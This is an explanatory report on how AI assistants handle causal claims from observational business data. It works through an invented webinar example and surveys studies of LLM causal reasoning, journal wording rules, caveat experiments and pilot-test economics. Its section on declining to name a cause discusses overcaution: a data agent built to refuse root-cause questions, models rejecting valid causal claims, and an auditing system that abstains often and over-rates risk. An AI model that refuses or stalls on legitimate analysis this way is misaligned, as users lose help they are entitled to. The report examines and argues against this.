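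E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.27 + √(1.27 × 0.27) ≈ 1.86.

A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it was 1.86 times as common among attendees and made renewal 1.86 times as likely, but not if both ratios were below 1.86.

A confounder can explain the association even if one of its two ratios is below the E-value of 1.86, provided the other is far enough above it. Large customers are only 1.5 times as likely to renew as smaller customers (90% against 60%), but 80% of attendees are large customers, against 20% of non-attendees, so *a* is 4. B is then (4 × 1.5) / (4 + 1.5 − 1) = 1.33, which is more than the 1.27 required.

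The E-value also depends on whether the analyst describes the outcome as renewing or leaving. Among the same 1,000 customers, 34% of those who did not attend left, compared with 16% of attendees, which gives a risk ratio of 2.1 and an E-value of about 3.7. Both E-values are correct, because a factor that changes the chance of renewing by a modest ratio can change the chance of leaving by a large one. But a report that gives only the 3.7 for leaving will make the finding look much sturdier than one that gives the 1.86 for renewing.

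VanderWeele and Ding propose no threshold for a good E-value. They note that twofold or threefold associations are not particularly common in biomedical and social research, and suggest comparing the E-value with the strength of the confounders the study measured. In one example, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk, which gives an E-value of 7.2. The E-value for breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia is 1.8, close to the webinar's, and they consider the evidence for a causal effect much weaker. They also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. For the webinar, that limit is a risk ratio of about 1.18, which gives an E-value of 1.65.

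An E-value cannot show whether a strong enough confounder exists. A low E-value is not evidence that the webinar has no effect, and selection bias or badly measured data can still distort the result when the E-value is high.

Some models can already calculate E-values. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) gave four models the main results of four published health studies, but not the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched all 11 published E-values, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. When asked how likely it was that hidden confounding explained each result, DeepSeek V3 always answered "possibly". The other three adjusted their answers to the size of the E-value, but the prompt had told them to take it into account.

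### Do models name the right confounders?

Xiang and colleagues also asked each model for three unmeasured confounders per study and judged the suggestions plausible. For the study of smoking and lung scarring, all four models listed exposure to dust or other hazards at work. But the researchers had no expert list to compare the suggestions with, and a suggestion can easily seem plausible. For a study of Alzheimer's drugs and survival, Gemini's list included how consistently patients took the drugs. Patients take the drugs after the treatment is chosen, so adjusting for how consistently they do so could hide part of the treatment's effect.

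Huntington-Klein and Murray had lists of confounders that several expert teams had already chosen for the Coronary Drug Project. They asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 172 variables, including 60 that experts were very unlikely to consider confounders. When asked simply whether each variable was a confounder, the models accepted about 70% of the variables in the experts' most recent diagram. However, they were more likely to accept variables that the experts had considered and removed than those the experts had newly added.

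The researchers also asked the models two separate questions about each variable: whether it was related to taking the pills, and whether it was related to dying. Based on the answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 89.5% of all the variables as confounders and o1-preview 93.6%. The rates were nearly as high among the non-confounders, so labeling the true confounders correctly was little evidence that the models could identify them. Part of the excess came from the scoring rule, which counted a variable as a confounder even if the model said it had only a statistical relationship with both taking the pills and dying. A variable affected by both would also have that relationship.

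These models are now two years old, but *SurroPilot* (2026) tested newer ones on data from a clinical trial. GPT-5.4 selected 88% of the background variables that experts had chosen, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano selected 91%. Both also correctly identified an immune-cell count at 20 weeks as a step between treatment and outcome rather than a background variable, which is the same distinction as between later product use and customer size. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset, and the share of expert choices a model finds doesn't show how many unnecessary variables it adds.

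Needless suggestions can cause problems when software acts on them. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that search for instrumental variables and check each candidate against a list of possible confounders. One confounder was too few for a proper check, but with more than ten, the checks became so strict that the system rejected plausible instruments without getting better results.

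### Writing the possibilities down first

Even with a good list, the assistant still has to work out which causal structures fit the data. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues tested models on this task with Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which each question describes the correlations among a few unnamed variables and asks whether a causal claim must be true. Their strict rule accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every structure that fits the data.

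In the firm's table, attendance, size and renewal are all correlated, but attendance and renewal are unrelated among customers of the same size. If there are no hidden confounders, three structures fit: size affects both attendance and renewal, attendance affects size, which affects renewal, or renewal affects size, which affects attendance. Attendance influences renewal in only one of these, so the claim does not follow from the data.

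Sun and colleagues had the model fill in a fixed form before answering, listing which variables are directly connected, which causal directions the data determine, and which remain open. The model then checks the claim against its form. This raised the average F1 score of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, from 77.5 to 86.5, with gains of 4 to 13 points across three runs. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model accepts most of the valid claims and few invalid ones.

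Extra thinking time does not explain the improvement. In the same set of runs, the model scored 67.6 when it wrote its preliminary analysis as ordinary prose and 73.0 when it answered directly. The model also used what was on the form. When the researchers hid the original question's data and substituted a form that implied the opposite answer, the model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model filled in the form, often because it failed to produce a usable one.

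GPT-5.4-mini, which started with a higher score, gained only 3 points in a single run. The benchmark also leaves out the hardest part of the manager's problem, because it supplies every relevant variable and gives the correlations as facts, whereas the firm's data has no column describing its account managers. An assistant could still use the method by writing down the competing diagrams before it writes about the webinar.

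Data alone cannot show which of the three webinar structures is correct. Someone has to add that a webinar does not make a customer larger. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should not make such causal judgements, because they learn which words occur together rather than what causes what, and their answers shift with word order and irrelevant text. They propose that models suggest where an algorithm should search, while statistical tests determine which causal arrows exist and which way they point.

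That is too strict for a business assistant, because statistical tests can't settle this question. The instability is a good reason for the assistant to show its causal arrows to the manager, who can quickly tell whether "size affects attendance" makes sense.

### Choosing what to test

A diagram can also suggest an experiment. ACED, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests whether agents can choose useful ones. In its repair task, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or data centre has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find a fix. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so general knowledge is little help. They also designed the systems so that a fix chosen from correlations alone usually fails. In some systems, for example, the correlation points in the opposite direction to the true effect.

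An agent's answer is accepted only if it recommends a fix that achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and gives a largely correct account of the cause. The acceptance rate was 43% for GPT-6 Astra, 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. It was below 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with downloadable weights, and zero for the weakest of the 12 models. By contrast, when the question already specified which effect to measure, 9 of 17 models answered at least 96% of questions correctly in their best setup.

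The table shows how far four models got in their first run on the 54 test systems.

| Model | Tested a control that mattered, by itself | Tried a fix that worked | Recommended a working fix and explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 44% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% |

Across all models, agents recommended a working fix 95% of the time once they had tried it, but they had difficulty finding one. The GPT-6 models usually tested the right control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. Single runs are noisy; GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate ranged from 22% to 43% over three runs.

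A simple script found fixes almost as often as the best agent. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them within the same budget. The script fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for random choices. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data, whereas the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see its full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. Even so, the script's success means that the ranked correlations from an automated insight tool can be a reasonable list of things to test.

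### Auditing a study that already exists

Sometimes the firm or ministry already has a study that claims an effect, and the assistant's job is to check its assumptions. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a system that does this for a common study design called difference-in-differences. Such a study compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed elsewhere. It assumes, among other things, that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. ARGUS uses a language model to look for the evidence behind 11 such assumptions and rates the risk on each.

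The researchers wrote a short artificial study with evidence for all 11 requirements, then planted one flaw at a time. ARGUS detected 8 of the 11 flaws, while a program that searched for keywords detected 2. The keyword program missed every flaw in which the text described a bad method in normal-sounding terms. ARGUS missed three flaws in which the researchers had removed the evidence, because it found no relevant passage and gave no verdict. GPT-4o, the model ARGUS uses, caught all 11 when it read the whole text once for each requirement, but the text was much shorter than a real paper.

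On 26 real economics papers, ARGUS abstained about 40% of the time. In a smaller trial on five papers, it rated the risk higher than two human annotators had in 25 of its 33 completed assessments. An assistant that finds fault this readily would do little to help a manager tell a weak study from a strong one. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

### What a useful caveat contains

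After all this work, the assistant still has to tell the manager what it found. "Correlation is not causation, and other factors may be involved" is true of almost any observational study, so it gives the manager nothing to check. A more useful caveat names a factor, says which way it probably distorts the result and proposes a check that would settle whether it matters:

"Large customers may be more likely both to attend and to renew, which would make the webinar look more effective than it is. Comparing attendees with non-attendees of the same size would show how much of the 18-point gap remains."

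The systematic review *Is There Any Association Between Periodontitis and Prostatic Alterations?* similarly checks whether each study mentions "confounding" and, separately, whether it names any specific variable that it did not adjust for. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* requires authors to explain how they dealt with measured and unmeasured confounding in observational studies, and encourages them to quantify how sensitive their results are to such confounding.

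The arrows show the likely direction of the bias. A factor that makes customers more likely both to attend and to renew makes the webinar look more effective than it is, while one that raises attendance but lowers renewal makes it look less effective. The table applies this to the explanations that could remain for the firm.

| Possible explanation | Likely distortion | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers attend more and renew more | Webinar looks too good | Compare customers of the same size |
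| Account managers urge some clients to attend | Too good if they urge satisfied clients, too bad if they urge unhappy ones | Ask the managers whom they urged, and compare those clients separately |
| Customers who have decided to stay attend more | Webinar looks too good | Invite a random half of customers, then compare everyone invited with everyone else |
| Software deletes attendees who left | Webinar looks too good | Compare the attendance records with the original registration list |

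A manager can correct a specific caveat if it is wrong. For example, if the analyst has already compared customers of the same size, the manager can say so and the assistant can drop the caveat about size. If the assistant can check an explanation with the available data, it should do so before writing, so that the manager reads "Among customers of the same size, attendees and non-attendees renewed at the same rate" instead of a warning about size.

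## When should an assistant hedge, recommend or decline?

An assistant may have only the two renewal rates, 84% for attendees and 66% for other customers. It could claim that the webinar lifts renewals, report that attendance is associated with renewal, or decline to discuss causes. Medical journals have debated much the same choice for years, and some have changed their approach since 2024.

### Should causal verbs require an experiment?

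The traditional rule reserves causal wording for randomised trials. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, quote the instructions for authors at *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, which permit words such as "effect" and "efficacy" only in reports of randomised trials and require all other studies to use the language of association or correlation. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* also forbids causal language in observational studies. In AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, a manuscript editor describes constantly having to remove such language.

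The rule is easy to apply because an editor checks one fact about the study and doesn't have to judge whether the researchers adjusted for the right confounders. A developer could give an assistant the same rule, which would keep it from writing "The webinar lifts renewals".

Critics object that authors who avoid causal language still reason about causes. *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology* (Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes, 2020) argues that psychologists make causal inferences implicitly and leave the assumptions unstated. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2023) retells an example about wine and heart disease from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. Adjusting for confounders makes sense only if researchers want to know whether wine affects heart disease. They would have no reason to adjust if they only wanted to know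 whether wine drinkers have less of it.

Grosz and colleagues compare the habit to a motte-and-bailey castle, whose defenders lived in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. An author benefits from the interesting causal reading of a result, but when a critic mentions a missing confounder, the author retreats to the claim that the study found only an association. Grosz and colleagues don't accuse authors of doing this on purpose. An assistant could do the same when summarizing a firm's webinar data, by writing "Attendance is associated with renewal. Invite every customer." If the webinar doesn't increase renewals, the statement about association is still true, but the firm will have spent money following the recommendation.

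Random assignment also doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo point out that nobody would trust a simple comparison from a trial in which many participants dropped out. Diener, Northcott and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Experiments*, cite a real randomised trial in which parachutes did not reduce deaths or major injuries among people who jumped from small aircraft parked on the ground.

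Diener and colleagues' more serious example is hormone replacement therapy. Large observational studies had suggested benefits, then a randomised trial found that the risks outweighed them, and use of the therapy fell sharply. The women in the trial were 63 on average, many of them years past menopause. When researchers reanalysed one of the observational studies to estimate the same effect in women 10 to 20 years past menopause, the results were very similar to the trial's. A later meta-analysis found that the therapy substantially reduced deaths among women under 60. The conclusion that the risks outweigh the benefits was therefore too broad, even though it came from a randomised trial. Similarly, a webinar trial that included only small customers would not show the webinar's effect on large ones.

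The statistician Andrew Gelman sees a weakness in the critics' case. In a blog post about *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*, he agrees with much of the paper but thinks it trusts statistical methods for non-experimental data far too much. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues, who favour explicit causal language, also warn that lifting the ban on it without better training and more checks could produce stronger claims without stronger evidence.

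Both sides would reject the claim "The webinar lifts renewals" if the only evidence were two percentages, but they disagree about what the assistant should write instead. Under the traditional rule, it would only describe the two groups. The critics would have it state the causal question and the assumptions needed to answer it from the figures. The critics' approach is more useful to a manager deciding whether to run another webinar, because a description alone doesn't answer the manager's question.

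### What journals have asked for since 2024

In a 2024 article, Bibbins-Domingo, *JAMA*'s editor in chief, and Dahabreh, one of its statistical editors, proposed that researchers reporting observational studies answer six questions: what the causal question is, what quantity would answer it, how the study was designed, what causal assumptions it makes, how the data can be used to answer the question, and whether a causal interpretation is tenable. Researchers who do this could use causal language, as long as they say that the interpretation is tenable only if certain assumptions hold. The proposal does not imply that most observational studies warrant a causal interpretation. *Causal Language for Studies Using Difference-in-Differences Analyses* continues the discussion for one common design.

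The *BMJ* has gone further in practice and now decides on causal wording case by case, according to Feeney and colleagues. In February 2026 it published guidance by Labrecque and Kezios, "How and when to use causal and associational language". As Feeney and colleagues summarise it, researchers with a causal question should report a causal estimate together with its assumptions, and should not fall back on associations they never set out to study. The guidance also distinguishes the true effect from the number the researchers computed, because only the assumptions connect the two.

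For the webinar, an assistant could write, "If attendees and other customers were otherwise alike, the webinar raised renewals by 18 points." This sentence uses a causal verb without overstating anything, and it shows the manager what to check. But a hurried reader could miss the "if", so the assistant should use this form only when the condition is plausible, and otherwise say outright that the groups differ. The condition is false in the invented firm, where most attendees are large customers and most of the others are small.

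Target trial emulation is a related reform in study design. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then analyse existing data to copy it as closely as possible. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* gives a 21-item checklist, known as TARGET, for reporting such studies. Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that *PLOS Medicine* asks authors to follow the checklist.

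The approach catches errors that careful wording would not fix. Suppose the firm runs its webinar every month and counts anyone who came at least once during the year as an attendee. Customers who leave in February have had two chances to attend, while those who stay until December have had twelve. Attendees will therefore appear more loyal even if the webinar has no effect on loyalty. A trial would start tracking all customers on the same day, and the analysis should do the same.

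*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a review of how well such studies reproduce trial results, expresses cautious optimism, especially about close emulations. Only 16 of its 49 studies reported using any guidance. The dispute over causal verbs now extends to the remedy's name. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to "emulation" because it suggests a likeness to a trial that observational data, with no random assignment, cannot achieve.

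### When cautious verbs make a study look better

Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues tested the critics' suspicion that vague wording protects weak studies. They recruited 142 people, mostly psychology researchers and doctoral students, and showed each of them the abstracts of two invented studies. One reported that children with better scientific reasoning in kindergarten were more likely to go to college. The other linked reading skills in third grade to later test scores. Both studies adjusted for only a few background factors and ended with a recommendation, such as more and better early science teaching.

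Each participant read two abstracts, one with explicit causal language ("causes") and the other with "predicts" instead. The recommendation stayed the same. Participants then rated the study's quality and how strongly it supported the recommendation, both from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | "Causes" | "Predicts" |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of design and analysis | 2.80 | 3.24 |
| Support for the recommendation | 2.07 | 2.24 |

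The design was identical, so the wording alone produced the higher quality rating. This result held in all four of the team's main analyses. The result for the recommendation is weaker. It was statistically significant only in the analysis that used every response, and it was close to zero among participants from two of the three places where the team recruited.

But even finding no difference would be a problem for the traditional rule. Better science teaching will send more children to college only if scientific reasoning affects college attendance. If cautious verbs made readers cautious, readers should therefore have found the recommendation less well supported by the "predicts" version, but they did not.

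The experiment doesn't show which rating was mistaken. Readers may have been too generous to "predicts" or too harsh on "causes". They thought the recommendations were weakly supported in both cases. Psychologists also learn to avoid causal verbs, so some may have marked down the causal abstracts for breaking a convention that managers don't know. Afterwards, 53 participants said that both abstracts had used explicitly causal language, which suggests that many of them read "predicts" as causal.

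Stovitz, Shrier and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating research findings*, gave each participant one of five linking terms and found that many saw no major difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects". Participants' answers were also associated with what they already believed about the subject. Each question began with a clear, simple description of the results, and Stovitz and colleagues think the answers might have varied more without it.

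A recommendation has to match the evidence, whichever verb comes before it. An assistant that replaces "lifts" with "predicts" but keeps "Invite every customer" has therefore changed very little. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues also strongly discourage the opposite shortcut, in which authors search their manuscripts for "predicts" and replace it with "causes".

Research on health news gives developers little reason to worry that caveats drive readers away. More cautious press releases got about as much coverage as less cautious ones, and trainee journalists were no less likely to choose a story with a caveat. But journalists read press releases for a living, and a manager who wants one line for a slide might have less patience with caveats.

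### Disclaimers, highlighted doubts and withheld answers

A caveat that readers notice can still do harm if it makes them reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot. They asked 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admissions test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was often wrong, including about half the time for the logic questions.

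One group got GPT-4o's advice unchanged. A second group also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information because the model might lack their full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model had generated with the least certainty. The fourth group got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

On the logic questions, all three changes made people better at rejecting wrong advice. Bo and colleagues also calculated how often people followed correct advice relative to wrong advice, and only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio. Withholding the answer and highlighting also seemed to make people ignore more of the correct advice, though this could be chance.

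None of the changes improved the ratio in the jar task. People who had to work out the answer themselves took significantly longer and were more likely to disregard advice that would have helped them. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice in full. None of the changes significantly affected overall accuracy in either task.

Making readers trust an assistant less in general is a poor goal. Suppose the assistant is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a warning makes readers discard one in ten of its answers at random. They avoid two wrong answers but lose eight right ones. The warning helps only if readers discard wrong answers at a much higher rate than right ones, or if a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good.

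The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is encouraging because it was the easiest change to make. But each participant saw it only four times, while a manager might see it under every chart for a year, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes. The disclaimer also gave no hint of what might be wrong. A caveat about customer size should help with both problems, because it appears only where size is a problem and gives the reader a way to check the advice. Bo and colleagues did not test such caveats.

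### Declining to name a cause and declining to help

An assistant could also refuse to answer causal questions about data that can't settle them, as one of Microsoft's data agents is meant to do when someone asks for a root cause. There is a reasonable case for this. A manager can't cite a refusal as evidence in a budget request. Refusing is also consistent. An assistant that judges each question separately will misjudge some, and if thousands of firms use it, they will all get the same kind of mistake.

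The argument against refusing is that the manager has to decide before the webinar anyway, and doing nothing means missing the benefit if the webinar works. A manager who gets no answer will probably rely on the raw 18-point gap and draw the inference that the refusal was supposed to prevent. Assistants that refuse these questions also end up refusing ones that the data can answer. Some models already reject valid causal claims, and a firm that has run a proper experiment should be told if the change it tested worked.

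AI developers' published rules also treat unhelpful answers as a problem. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The spec ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for confidence that matches the evidence and treats excessive caution as a real harm.

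The 2024 ranking is hard to apply to the webinar because "The webinar lifts renewals" could turn out to be right by luck. An assistant can solve this by being confident about the evidence instead of the effect. It can say without hedging, "These figures do not show whether the webinar raised renewals," and then help with the decision.

The assistant should decline only the causal claim and help with the rest of the request. If a manager asks for a slide headed "Webinar lifts renewals 18 points", the assistant should decline to write that heading, explain why in a sentence, and offer "Attendees renewed at 84%, others at 66%" instead. It can still list other explanations for the gap, work out how large an effect the webinar would need to be worth its price, and design a test.

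### Deciding before there is proof

Suppose it would cost the firm $50 per customer to offer the webinar to 10,000 customers, or $500,000 in total, and each extra renewal is worth $400. For simplicity, assume that everyone who gets the offer attends, and that the webinar either raises renewals by 18 points or does nothing. If it works, the firm gains 1,800 renewals worth $720,000, for a profit of $220,000. If it doesn't, the firm loses the $500,000.

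Let *p* be the probability that the effect is real. The expected profit from offering the webinar to everyone is

*p* × $720,000 − $500,000,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 500/720, or about 69%. At 50%, the firm should expect to lose $140,000, so it would do better to drop the idea.

But the firm could also run a pilot. Suppose that for $20,000 it can find out whether the effect is real, and then go ahead only if it is. The expected profit is now

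*p* × $220,000 − $20,000,

which at 50% comes to $90,000. The pilot makes money because it lets the firm avoid the $500,000 loss while keeping its chance of the $220,000 profit.

| Probability that the effect is real | Offer to everyone now | Pilot first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$464,000 | −$9,000 | $0 |
| 50% | −$140,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| 80% | $76,000 | $156,000 | $0 |
| 98% | $205,600 | $195,600 | $0 |

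The pilot is the best choice for any probability *p* between about 9% and 96%. Nobody can work out *p* from the two renewal rates alone, because it depends on what the manager knows about webinars and customers. An assistant that announced "a 50% chance" would be making up a number. It doesn't need one here, since a manager who thinks the effect is 20% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely should both run the pilot.

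For $20,000 the firm can run a pilot that offers the webinar to 400 randomly chosen customers and compares them with another 400. The measured difference will usually be within about six points of the true one, which is precise enough to distinguish an effect of 18 points from zero, but not 10 points from 15. That second distinction could matter because the firm breaks even when the webinar raises renewals by 12.5 points ($500,000 ÷ $400 = 1,250 extra renewals). The firm would lose money on an effect of 8 points, even though the effect was real.

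Waiting for the result may also cost money. If the delay cut the $220,000 profit by $150,000, the pilot would still be worth $15,000 at a probability of 50%. If it cut the profit by more than $180,000, the firm would be better off dropping the idea.

The right answer also depends on the price of the action. If the firm could get the same effect by sending out a recording for $20,000, it would break even at a probability of only about 3%. At a probability of 50%, a pilot at the same price would make no sense. The assistant could then recommend sending the recording while saying plainly that nobody knows whether it works. Weak evidence can justify a cheap action without justifying a causal claim. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* similarly argues that in medicine, action under uncertainty should depend on the consequences of each kind of error. Regulators, for example,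 guard mainly against approving useless drugs because that mistake can be very expensive.

### eBay's search advertisements

eBay once faced a version of the webinar problem with its online advertising. Klotz's *The Perils of Applying AI Prediction to Complex Decisions* describes a 2012 study in which the company's own economists found that some advertisements that had appeared hugely effective were not worth their cost. They had brought in no new customers, because the people who saw them were already on their way to the site.

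Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, explains the mechanism to Klotz. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine will very likely end up at eBay whether or not an advertisement appears. If the person clicks on the advertisement and buys something, the records show a sale after a click, but the intention to visit eBay produced both. In the same way, the early decision to renew could produce both attendance and renewal.

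Athey sees the same confusion in software that tells call centres whom to call. The software predicts who will buy if called, but the firm wants to know whose decision a call would change, and the keenest buyers may buy without one. Similarly, hotels charge more in busy periods, so their records show high prices alongside full rooms, and a careless analyst could conclude that raising prices fills hotels. More records of the same kind would not help in either case. The firm needs to compare similar customers at different prices, or with and without a call, which usually requires an experiment.

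Unlike with the webinar, the firm was already paying for the advertisements, so it could test them by pausing some. The firm saves the price of the paused advertisements and loses only the sales they would have brought in. An assistant reviewing an existing programme should look for tests of this kind, because a manager may agree to a pause even if they would never fund a study.

eBay is a memorable example partly because the correlation was so misleading, so it can't indicate how often advertising data mislead. It does show that a firm with plenty of data and skilled analysts can pay for an effect that isn't there.

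### One paragraph in three versions

An assistant with the two renewal rates and the costs, but no record of customer size, might write this:

> The webinar lifts renewals by 18 points. Customers who attend discover features they would otherwise miss, and they stay. Offering it to all 10,000 customers would bring 1,800 extra renewals worth $720,000, for a profit of $220,000. We recommend going ahead this quarter.

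The arithmetic is correct, but everything depends on the verb in the first sentence, and the second sentence supports it with a reason that nobody has checked. An assistant that has learned to be careful might write this instead:

> Webinar attendance may be associated with somewhat higher renewal among some customers. This does not show that the webinar causes renewal, since other factors may be involved. Further research is needed, but the firm may still wish to consider expanding the webinar.

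This is worse than it looks. It hedges the one thing that the firm knows for certain, which is that attendees renewed more often, and it leaves out both percentages. It names no factor that the manager could check. It then leans towards expanding the webinar anyway, so a manager who wants to go ahead will find permission in it. A better version is about twice as long:

> Customers who attended the webinar renewed at 84%, and others at 66%. These figures don't show whether the webinar caused the difference, because large customers may be more likely both to attend and to renew. Offering it to all 10,000 customers would cost $500,000 and pay off only if it raised renewals by at least 12.5 percentage points. Unless you have other strong evidence that it would, I recommend first offering it to 400 randomly chosen customers, for $20,000, and comparing their renewal rate with that of 400 others.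 If their rate is at least 12.5 points higher, I recommend offering it to everyone.

In the invented firm, where the webinar has no effect, a manager who follows the first version loses $500,000, while one who follows the third loses $20,000.

Experiments support some parts of the third version. Removing causal verbs made readers less likely to summarise a study in causal terms, and adding a note that the study could not establish a cause lowered their agreement that it had. But many people still draw causal conclusions from two plain averages, and a warning did not undo the effect of a persuasive chart.

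The evidence for naming customer size is indirect, because none of these experiments compared a specific caveat with a general one. People seemed to ignore a general warning about correlation when the answers gave them no reason to think it applied, and a specific alternative explanation gives them one.

The argument for the conditional recommendation is a calculation, which shows that a manager who follows it will do better on average, but not that managers will follow it. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues' experiment does support changing the recommendation along with the verb, since their readers found an unconditional recommendation at least as convincing after the cautious verb "predicts" as after a causal one.
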